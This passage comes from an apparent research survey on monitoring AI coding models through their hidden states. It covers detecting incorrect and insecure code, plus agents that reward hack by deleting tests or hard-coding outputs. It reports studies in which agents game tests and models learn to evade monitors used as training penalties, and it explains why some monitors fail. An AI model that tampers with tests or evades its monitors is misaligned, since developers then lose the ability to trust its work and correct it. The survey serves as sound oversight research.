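| CodeLlama-7B | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

The direction did slightly worse than a random choice in all four models. Few of the programs were correct, so the differences are small, but the earlier advantage did not appear. Results on HumanEval were mixed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the direction's top choice was correct for 85.1% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for a random choice and 80.2% for the most probable program. In OpenCoder-8B, its top choice was correct for 63.6% of tasks, compared with 76.9% for a random choice. Directions built from other data sometimes did better, but few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

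### Other prompts and other training data

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much the result depends on the method. They tried 576 configurations on the same four models and two benchmarks, varying the wording of the prompt, the source of the training pairs, the token positions they read and how they built the direction. As a simpler alternative to PCA, they used the difference between the averages for correct and incorrect programs.

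The best configurations picked the right candidate 77.4% of the time on BigCodeBench and 79.4% on HumanEval, both in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. No configuration was best on both benchmarks. With a neutral prompt and the difference of averages, averaging the hidden states over the whole program picked the right candidate 71 to 77% of the time on BigCodeBench, compared with 48 to 54% when using only the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64% for the whole program.

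Only the difference of averages helped on both benchmarks. PCA keeps the one direction along which the pairs vary most, which might reflect length or formatting. The difference of averages captures everything that consistently separates the two groups, which includes correctness but also any difference in style between reference solutions and model-written code.

Changing the training pairs lowered accuracy, especially on BigCodeBench. These are averages over all configurations:

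| Source of training pairs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, a set of simple Python exercises | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks invented by a language model | 22% | 42% |

On BigCodeBench, the source of the training pairs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy. Some configurations transferred well to HumanEval. For example, a direction from MBPP+ in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 79.1% accuracy there, perhaps because MBPP+ and HumanEval both consist of short exercises. Code from an agent working in a large repository resembles neither set, so the agent's developer would need training pairs from that kind of work.

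### Pairs that differ only in the bug

Ribeiro and colleagues expected cleaner pairs to produce a better direction. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement, and kept the edited programs, called mutants, that failed the tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

A direction built from the BigCodeBench mutants distinguished an original from its mutant in 83.3% of new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. On the test with four candidates, it was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions built from independent failed attempts at the same tasks. Choosing the layer on benchmark data instead of mutants raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the gap. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for mutants and 52.8% for independent failed attempts. Adding mutants with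 renamed variables and other harmless rewrites changed the results little on either benchmark.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy and judging independent attempts are different tasks. Authorship is another possible explanation. An original and its mutant both come from the reference solution, so a direction built from them can't learn to recognise reference solutions. Removing the authorship cue lowered performance by 37 points on BigCodeBench, where the models' probabilities suggest that the cue was strong, but by only 5 on HumanEval, where choosing the most probable candidate was right 21 to 37% of the time. Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would build the direction from correct and incorrect programs by the same model, then use it to rank other programs by that model.

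### Signals before and during generation

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had five open models each write ten solutions per task, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each answer during generation. For each model, they trained a small neural network to predict from this hidden state whether the program would pass its tests. Each network was trained only on its own model's correct and incorrect programs, so it could not use differences between models to predict correctness. The networks can assess a single program without ranking it against others.

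On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the classifiers were right 73 to 79% of the time. Classifiers that read only the finished code were right 64 to 75% of the time, so the hidden states seemed to add some useful information. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69% when the researchers trained the classifiers on MBPP, another set of simple exercises, and tested them on HumanEval. For two of the five models, calling every program correct would have been more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini, which read the code without access to hidden states, was right 93 to 97% of the time on HumanEval, although the benchmark's solutions have been public for years.

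Bui and colleagues attribute the fall partly to differences between the benchmarks' prompts, since hidden states reflect the wording of the task as well as the code. In a preliminary test, training on mixed prompts raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. This sensitivity to prompt wording matters for monitoring because a coding agent's prompt can change at every step as the agent reads files and receives test output.

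The researchers also tested functions written for existing projects and report accuracies of 75 to 86%. But most of those functions failed their tests, so by the dataset's counts, calling every function incorrect would have been right about 75 to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

Of the error types, the classifier did worst on out-of-range list indexes, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.82 for incorrect code overall, but there were only 19 such cases. If the result holds up, missing bounds checks may also be hard to detect, because they lead to the same kind of error.

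The best place to read the signal also depends on the model. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) found the strongest signal at the last token of the answer in DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, but at the last token of the code itself in CodeLlama. Their system, AutoProbe, learns how to weight several layers and token positions. It assessed code security up to 18% more accurately than the method of Bui and colleagues.

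Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, read the hidden states even earlier, at the end of the prompt. They searched for sparse autoencoder features whose activity predicted that Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, would fail on MBPP tasks. Because the model has not yet written any code at this point, such a feature can't detect a flaw in the code and can at most predict that the model will fail, perhaps because the task is hard.

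The best feature for predicting incorrect code had an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng suggest using it as an alarm. For an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that are right, and the formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature flagged incorrect programs with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But the model solved only 29.9% of the tasks, so flagging every program would give a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. By these measures, the feature was no better than a constant alarm, and it must have flagged nearly all the correct programs too. Its AUROC was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a constant alarm.

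Steering used a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs. Adding its direction to the hidden states fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's success rate, about 28 of every 1,000 programs would be fixed and 44 broken. Removing the direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. After the removal, the model often wrote comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be needed for writing any code rather than for getting it right.

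*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) also reports F1 scores that are hard to interpret. The researchers ran buggy and repaired Java functions through Gemma 2B and the much older and smaller GPT-2 Small. They then trained classifiers on the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the buggy and repaired versions.

| Source of bugs | Number of bugs | Best F1 |
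|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, recent bugs from public projects | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J, older bugs from public projects | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval in Java, with inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 |

Half the functions in each set were buggy, so calling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The 0.89 is more impressive, but with a fifth of the data held out for testing, it was measured on only about 36 functions. The best result on Defects4J came from GPT-2 Small, which can barely write working code. This suggests the classifier used simple patterns in the text. Melo and colleagues raise this possibility and note that other researchers found seemingly meaningful features even in models with random weights.

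### Ranking vulnerable functions above their fixes

Wiryadi ran the most direct test of security signals in a reviewer model. The experiment used five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and worked as follows:

1. The training data came from SVEN, a public collection of functions before and after security fixes. The Python examples covered four types of weakness. In path traversal, an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. The other three let an attacker insert operating-system commands, web-page scripts or database commands.
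2. For each reviewer, Wiryadi trained a linear probe to distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones, trying different layers and ways of combining tokens. All code from a given project stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data, so near-copies could not inflate the score.
3. The main test used 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Python projects, none of them belonging to the four training types. In 147 cases, the fix had changed only one function.
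4. The probe scored the vulnerable function and its fixed version separately. It succeeded if the vulnerable one scored higher.
5. For comparison, Wiryadi asked the same reviewer whether each function contained a vulnerability. The prompt gave no examples, gave a few worked examples, or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The reviewer answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" also gives a score that can rank the two functions. The table uses this score for the prompts and shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable function higher in the 147 cases. Guessing gives 50%, and an asterisk marks prompts that did significantly worse than the probe.

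| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7%* | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 44.5%* | 56.5% | 35.4%* | 45.6%* | 49.3%* |
| Prompt without examples | 43.8%* | 49.0% | 33.6%* | 48.6%* | 50.3% |

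All five probes beat guessing, so something they learned from four types of weakness carried over to other types. The effect is modest. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, runs from 53 to 69%. The probes did better on 169 other cases involving the training types, ranking 65 to 80% of them correctly.

The probe's lead over the best prompt was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which also failed to give a verdict more often than any other reviewer. When prompted without examples, this model's output probabilities ranked the pair correctly in only 33.6% of cases. Reversing the rankings would have made them correct about 66% of the time, more often than the probe. Discovering that they should be reversed would require labelled examples, but so does training the probe. At least in this model, the output probabilities seem to have contained a usable signal.

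The written answers were much less useful. Depending on the prompt and model, the reviewer gave the same written verdict for both functions in 72 to 97% of cases. It called the vulnerable function vulnerable and the fixed one safe in only 1 to 13%. A team that relies on a reviewer's written verdict could gain a lot from a probe, but it might gain nearly as much by reading the reviewer's probabilities after step-by-step reasoning.

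Wiryadi did not compare the probe with a simple classifier that uses only the text. Security fixes often add a check, so even a function's length might help identify the fixed version. Token counts nearly matched a probe in Troshin and Chirkova's hardest test, so the comparison is worth making.

In preliminary tests on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance. The cause could be the language, the type of weakness or the small number of examples. C and C++ are the languages in which a missing bounds check is most likely to let an attacker corrupt memory, so the gap is serious for a security monitor.

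### A vector for security

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built a security vector and used it to steer models as they wrote code. Each prompt showed a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B in random order. They added the letter of the secure version to the prompt and saved the model's hidden state at that letter, then did the same with the letter of the insecure version. The security vector is the secure state minus the insecure state, averaged over many prompts. After about 50 pairs, further examples hardly changed it.

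Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Security vectors from Python, C++ and Java had cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with one another. Security and correctness vectors were much less similar, at 0.02 and 0.09 in two general-purpose Llama models and 0.19 to 0.44 in three code models. A monitor trained to detect incorrect code therefore can't be expected to also detect insecure code.

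Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. They illustrate this with two functions that store passwords, one secure and one using MD5, an outdated algorithm. Some tokens' hidden states pointed along the security vector in the secure function, and some pointed the opposite way in the insecure one. But MD5 is well known as a sign of weak security, so the states might just reflect the name. An example also can't show how often the signal would catch a flaw or appear in safe code.

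The steering results are more solid. The researchers tested six models on 91 programming tasks in Python, C and C++. In all six models, adding the vector raised the share of programs that were both secure and functional. The share rose from 52.8% to 60.3% in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, but only from 45.5% to 46.4% in StarCoder2-7B. Subtracting the vector lowered the share in four models and raised it slightly in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, though those rises were small enough to be chance. When models had to choose between two versions of a program, steering pushed them towards the insecure version more easily than towards the secure one.

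Like the experiments that steered variable types, these results show that a vector can influence what a model writes, but they don't measure how well the vector would work as a detector.

### Comparing two versions and raising an alarm

Most of these experiments asked which of several versions of a program was better. A monitor usually has one version and must decide whether to raise an alarm. The difference is easiest to see by splitting a detector's score into two parts:

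score = b + f

Here b depends on the program's subject, length and style, and f is the effect of the flaw. If the vulnerable version and its fix are otherwise alike, both have the same b, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only f. An alarm compares a single score with a fixed threshold, and b can easily outweigh f. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

| Program | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
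|---|---|---|
| Login page | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| File upload | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Search form | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The detector scores the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in all three pairs. But with a threshold of 0.5, it flags both versions of the file upload and nothing else. Its recall and false-positive rate are both 33%, no better than flagging a third of the functions at random. A threshold of 0.17 catches all three vulnerable versions but also flags two of the three fixed ones.

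Wiryadi tested the probes with a fixed threshold on new functions, using the four types of weakness from training, and they were right 72 to 77% of the time. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75% of vulnerable functions and 75% of safe ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 functions an agent writes are vulnerable. It would catch seven or eight of the vulnerable functions and raise about 248 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Wiryadi reports only rankings for unfamiliar types of weakness, and describes a reliable fixed threshold as the main step still needed for deployment.

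Some monitoring tasks do provide two versions, because a monitor can compare an existing file before and after an agent edits it. Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest using correctness scores this way in the automatic checks that many projects run on every change. But an edit that adds a feature changes b as well as f. New files have no earlier version, and a comparison won't reveal a flaw that was in the file before the edit. A second model could write an alternative version for comparison, but the detector might respond to which model wrote the code instead of the code's quality.

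### Mistakes and planted flaws

The labels in these studies came from test results, recorded fixes, deliberate edits or prepared pairs of secure and insecure code. None recorded whether a model meant to cause harm. This is a particular problem for detectors trained on test results, because a code backdoor can pass every test. The labels that Bui and colleagues used would mark such a program as correct, and a classifier trained on them would learn to accept it.

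A security probe might still flag the weakness, but a reviewer that receives only the code can't tell a planted flaw from an identical accidental one. Even with access to the agent's own internal states, a classifier trained on ordinary failed attempts has no examples of planted flaws to learn from.

A model that writes insecure code while its hidden states mark the code as insecure may not be doing so deliberately. Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that models may favor consistency with the surrounding text over security. An agent that copies the careless style of an existing project could produce the same pattern without any aim to harm the user. To train a detector of intent, researchers need the same kind of flaw written both by accident and on purpose, preferably by the same model. This is one reason they build backdoored models.

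## Detecting test tampering and hard-coded answers during code generation

Reward hacking is easier to label than intent because a deleted test or a hard-coded answer is visible in the finished files, whatever the agent's reason for it. Researchers can therefore collect many examples from one model and train a classifier on the hidden states that the model computed while writing them. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) did this with 173,561 recorded runs of a small coding agent.

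### Attempts and successful exploits

The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, working on programming-contest problems. It had up to three turns per problem and saw the test results after each failed turn. In one version of the task, it could edit both its solution and the test file. In the other, the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only in the solution, such as by hard-coding the expected outputs or recognising the visible inputs. Twelve hidden test cases per problem showed whether a solution worked.

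An agent may cheat and still fail the visible tests, for example by deleting two test cases but failing a third. Jiang and colleagues gave every run two labels. ACT is positive if the final files contain a shortcut, and OUTCOME is positive only if the run also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

| Run | ACT | OUTCOME |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes failing tests, passes the rest, fails the hidden tests | yes | yes |
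| Deletes some tests but still fails another | yes | no |
| Special-cases the visible inputs, yet passes the hidden tests | yes | no |
| Honest solution with a bug that only the hidden tests reveal | no | no |

A GPT-5.4 judge labelled 136,900 of the runs. The rest had failed the visible tests without changing them, and they counted as honest. In a blind audit of 305 test runs, a human annotator agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

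The ACT labels describe finished files, so they miss cheating that leaves no trace in those files. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, on real software tasks, agents retrieved solution material in 4.32% of runs and solved the task in 72.34% of those runs. A monitor trained on ACT labels has no examples of this retrieval to learn from.

Agents also cheat more often on some problems than others, so the researchers computed the AUC separately for each problem, comparing cheating runs only with honest runs on the same problem. They then averaged the AUCs over the 239 test problems that had both kinds of run, none of which appeared in the training data.

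### Pooling token scores

A probe gives every token a score, but an alarm needs one score for the whole answer. The main HackTrace monitor joins each token's hidden states from layers 18 and 24, rescales them and applies a linear probe. It then averages the eight highest token scores:

S = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈) / 8

where u₁ to u₈ are those eight scores.

A shortcut may take up one line of a long file, so averaging suspicion scores over all the tokens can dilute the evidence. Suppose a cheating answer has four tokens with scores of −1, 0, 3 and 5, and an honest answer scores 2 on every token. The cheating answer's mean is 1.75, so ranking by the mean makes the honest answer look more suspicious. Averaging only the top two scores gives 4 for the cheating answer and 2 for the honest one, which ranks them correctly.

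On the test problems, the top-eight average reached an AUC of 0.987, the mean 0.974 and the last token 0.971. The three methods differed much more when the kind of cheating changed between training and testing. After training only on runs with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating was test tampering, the last-token probe scored 0.592 on read-only tests, the mean 0.785 and the top-eight average 0.959. Training on both versions raised all three to at least 0.995 on read-only tests, so the training data should include every kind of cheating the monitor is supposed to catch.

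### Hidden states compared with the finished files

Jiang and colleagues compared the monitor with a simple classifier that uses 22 static features of the finished files. Fifteen of these describe changes to the tests, such as the number of test cases removed, and the other seven describe the solution, such as how many expected outputs appear in it word for word. A combined detector puts the static score and three hidden-state scores on a common scale and adds them.

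The table also includes a self-report probe, which runs the model again on the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the fixed answer "Yes", and reads the hidden state at the end.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, top-eight average | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| 22 static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
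| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 30.8 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files take a shortcut | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Whether the agent edited the tests | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.01 ms |

The monitor needs little extra computation because the agent has already computed the hidden states. The combined detector checks a whole answer in a third of the time the agent takes to generate a single token, which is about 25 ms. These timings come from processing one answer at a time and might differ on a busy server.

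The hidden states add little to the static features as measured by AUC, and do slightly worse than them when tests are editable. The benefit is clearer at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the static features caught 75% of the shortcuts, the hidden states 92% and the combined detector 99%. But when only the cases with editable tests are counted, the static features caught 93% and the hidden states 71%. The judge that assigned the labels also received an analysis of the changes to the tests, which may inflate the static features' results.

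Most of this cheating was easy to find in the text. In one analysis of read-only runs, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut, so the hidden states may partly reflect those words. But the words can't be the whole explanation, because a closely related hidden-state monitor still had an AUC of 0.980 on a later set of 2,132 solutions that contained no telltale words such as "hardcode" or "expected".

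In a repeat of the editable-test experiment, Llama-3.1-8B cheated almost entirely by changing tests. The static features scored 0.995, the top-eight monitor 0.920 and the combined detector 0.987, so adding hidden states to the static features made detection slightly worse. For test tampering, comparing the test file before and after the agent's work seems to be the better first check.

### Monitors trained only on successful exploits

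The choice of training label mattered more than the choice of detector. When tests were editable, hidden-state monitors trained on OUTCOME detected successful exploits with AUCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but their AUCs for detecting attempts were only 0.133 to 0.650. At 0.133, a monitor ranks an honest run as more suspicious than a run with an attempted exploit in about 87% of comparisons. Monitors trained on ACT detected attempts with AUCs of 0.962 to 0.998.

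This may be because 97.6% of the successful exploits in the training data came from read-only tests, which left the OUTCOME monitors with few examples of successful test tampering. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained new monitors only on runs with editable tests, with 294 positive examples under either label. A hidden-state monitor trained on ACT scored 0.941 on attempts, and one trained on OUTCOME scored 0.435.

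OUTCOME training also labels failed cheating attempts as harmless. Leaving them out raised this monitor's score only from 0.435 to 0.509, so the conflicting labels explain only a small part of its failure. On read-only tests, where cheating usually succeeded, the top-eight monitor scored 0.997 with either label.

Successful exploits are the easiest to find automatically, because the code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Developers are therefore likely to build monitors from these cases, and such a monitor may rate an agent that tries and fails to cheat as safer than one that makes an honest mistake.

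### Detection before the turn ends

Since hidden states are available while the agent writes, a monitor could interrupt the agent before it runs the code. The researchers cut the agent's final turn short at several points and scored what it had written up to each point.

| Share of final turn written | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
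| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 | 0.833 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 | 0.917 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.982 |

When the agent can edit the tests, the monitor already performs well while most of the final answer is still unwritten. By then, half of the run is over on average, and the agent may already have changed a test in an earlier turn, which the hidden states would also reflect. Early detection therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had planned to cheat. When the tests are read-only, the signal grows as the agent writes, which suggests that the monitor is mainly detecting the shortcut as it appears in the code.

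The researchers measured timing by replaying stored runs, so they knew how long each turn would be, information a live monitor would not have. They also didn't record where in the turn the shortcut began, so an AUC of 0.917 at the halfway point doesn't show that the alarm would have come before the cheating.

### Prompts that permitted shortcuts

The agent's instructions encouraged the behaviour that the monitor had to detect. Both prompts told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only prompt added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. An agent with that permission has no reason to hide a shortcut, which may be why the agent described its shortcuts openly in so many solutions.

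Jiang and colleagues tested the finished monitors on runs with more neutral prompts. Without the permission, shortcuts on read-only tests fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000. The top-eight monitor, using the main experiment's threshold, caught 73% of these 37 runs and flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, which is about 27 correct alarms and 4 false ones. That is a good ratio for such rare behaviour, although the 37 cases came from only 10 problems.

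When the agent could edit the tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" made no such difference. The agent took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs without the phrase, compared with 16.3% with it. The monitor caught 82% of the runs with shortcuts and flagged 3% of the honest runs. Access to the test file seems to have been enough to produce tampering.

The study used two small models and short runs. Gui reports that frontier models differ in how far they escalate their attempts, and that some recognised they were in a sandboxed benchmark and still tried to cheat. No one has shown that a monitor like this works on frontier models. HackTrace also covers only cheating on the assigned task, which is easier to detect than a hidden side task.

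### Labels that name the model instead of the behaviour

In an earlier study, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor without judging each answer. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: a "control" version on ordinary instructions and a "hack" version on examples of reward hacking in everyday tasks, not specifically code. They ran hidden states from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier on the resulting features to identify which version had produced them. The monitor averages the classifier's scores over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5.

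These labels are easy to produce, but they mark every answer from the hack version as a hack, including honest ones. A classifier can then succeed by detecting any lasting effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, whose fine-tuning data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90% reward hacking. The monitor's average score rose with that percentage, although it levelled off in Qwen. The average would be useful for checking whether a fine-tuned model has learned to reward hack. The trend is weaker evidence that the monitor can identify reward hacking in single answers, because a detector of fine-tuning style would produce the same trend.

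The comparison with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers is more relevant. For the mixed versions, the monitor's F1 against those judgments ranged from 0.760 to 0.946. The paper does not compare these scores with the F1 of a monitor that flags every answer, which would be high if most answers were hacks.

While the models reasoned in writing, the score started high and declined in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. A rule such as "read the first 100 tokens" would therefore suit Llama but not Qwen.

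### Signals that precede reward hacking in training

A model usually learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, which reinforces whichever of its many attempts earn a high reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs before the cheating became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses, and saved copies of the model during training.

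At each stage they showed the model the same set of problems and solutions and measured three abilities separately:

- Task correctness: does the model recognise whether the solution really solves the problem?
- Expected reward: does it predict whether the flawed tests will accept the solution?
- Exploit reasoning: can it explain how a solution could pass those tests without solving the problem?

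The researchers asked the model about each ability, and two other language models scored its replies from 0 to 5. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model replied. For each ability, they computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring replies. These directions identified high-scoring replies with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for expected reward and 0.85 for exploit reasoning.

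| Ability | First clear in hidden states | First clear in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | step 22 | step 27 |
| Expected reward | step 43 | step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | step 96 | step 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts at two checks in a row, began around step 164. Monitoring the replies alone would have given a warning about 60 steps earlier, and the hidden states added only 4 to 7 steps to that lead. Beigi and colleagues also computed the directions at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun, and applied them to earlier copies of the model, so a developer watching a first training run would not have had them in time.

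The combined score from the replies helped forecast hacking. Copies of the model that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on all three abilities were hacking in 37% of attempts twenty steps later. Copies that already hacked in 15 to 30% of attempts but had low scores reached only 25%.

The abilities also remained after the behaviour became rare. When the researchers switched to an accurate reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. A low rate of cheating in a retrained model is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the ability to cheat.

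Removing all three directions from the hidden states lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, so the directions do influence hacking. Accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%, but the removal also reduced honest, partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so its effects were not limited to cheating.

The written reasoning left out almost a third of the exploit reasoning revealed in replies to direct questions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) likewise reports that monitors reading only a model's reasoning can miss reward hacks in its code, even when nothing in training rewards concealment.

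### Monitors as training penalties

A monitor can do more than raise alarms. During reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract its score from the reward:

new reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training may reward the model for evading the monitor as well as for solving the task.

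In one of HackTrace's training experiments with λ = 0.5, the monitor gave an average score of 0.88 to cheating solutions that passed and 0.16 to failed attempts. The reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56 for cheating and −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08 for failing, so cheating still gave the higher reward on problems that the model could not solve. With the same scores, failing would give the higher reward once λ exceeded about 1.4. At λ = 2, for example, the reward would be −0.76 for cheating and −0.32 for failing.

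The results broadly follow this arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With λ = 0.5, 81% of passing solutions still cheated. With λ = 1, the share was 30% in the first 120 steps but fell to zero in longer training, which the arithmetic does not predict. All these experiments used read-only tests and the prompt that permitted hard-coding, so the high starting rate is partly due to the instructions.

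Jiang and colleagues also used other detectors as the penalty. In the table, λ is 10, "cheating" is the share of passing solutions that cheat, and "honest" is the share of all attempts that pass honestly.

| Penalty based on | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, top-eight average | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
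| Self-report probe | 3.9% | 32.8% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| 22 static features | 2.5% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Word frequencies in the files | 4.7% | 29.0% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

The hidden-state penalty left the least cheating, but the static-feature penalty left only slightly more and preserved more honest solutions. The word-frequency penalty failed because the model learned to cheat in ways that the word-frequency detector missed. The detector's AUC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

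A cheating rate can also be low mainly because the model has almost stopped writing code. This happened under a penalty based on an earlier self-report probe, which was trained on less complete labels and scored honest code too high. The cheating rate was zero, but by step 360, 90% of the final solution files were empty, compared with 21% under a hidden-state penalty. Developers who use such penalties need to track honest successes as well as cheating.

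Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report much less success. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The prompt didn't encourage this, but all ten unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking. The researchers tried using two realistic monitors to penalize reward hacking, a probe trained on general examples of deception and a much larger language model acting as a judge, but most runs still ended in it.

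A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of success. Artificial monitors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels, did as well as or better than the realistic ones when they were 70 or 90% accurate, even where the realistic ones were at least as accurate at the start.

If a monitor's errors are random, the model can't learn to exploit them. In this environment, a correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor subtracted 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, hacking earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty has the higher expected reward. A realistic monitor repeats the same mistakes, and once the model finds them, the monitor's initial accuracy no longer reflects how often it catches hacks.

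The probe's training data probably explain much of the difference from HackTrace. The deception probe had an AUC of 0.84 on this kind of cheating. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on answers from three earlier runs in the same environment had an AUC of 0.983 and suppressed hacking. The HackTrace monitor was also trained on the same model's cheating on the same kind of task. But in runs not used to train the more specific probe, Wong and colleagues still found signs that the model was learning to evade it, even though visible hacking stayed low.

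The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had nearly the same accuracy before training (85% and 86%), but models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable of the two, solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason in writing helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Developers can also discard flagged attempts instead of penalising them, which gives the model less information about the monitor. With probes, discarding removed the signs of learned evasion, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with judges. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that discarding forbidden attempts did not reliably prevent hacking in a number puzzle called Countdown. A penalty based on hidden states suppressed the hacking,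 and the effect carried over to chess.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) applied a fixed penalty when the model had actually hacked, so its results suggest what a penalty can achieve when detection is accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty also lowered the hacking rate on tasks outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. This method requires labels that exist only where someone can verify the cheating, and a developer has less need of a probe in those cases.

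After a monitor has been used as a penalty in training, its scores are no longer reliable evidence that the penalty worked. A separate detector can help, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In HackTrace, a hidden-state monitor not used in training flagged 96% of the shortcuts the model had learned under the word-frequency penalty. But in experiments by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers.

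## Detecting sabotage and backdoors in experimental models and agents

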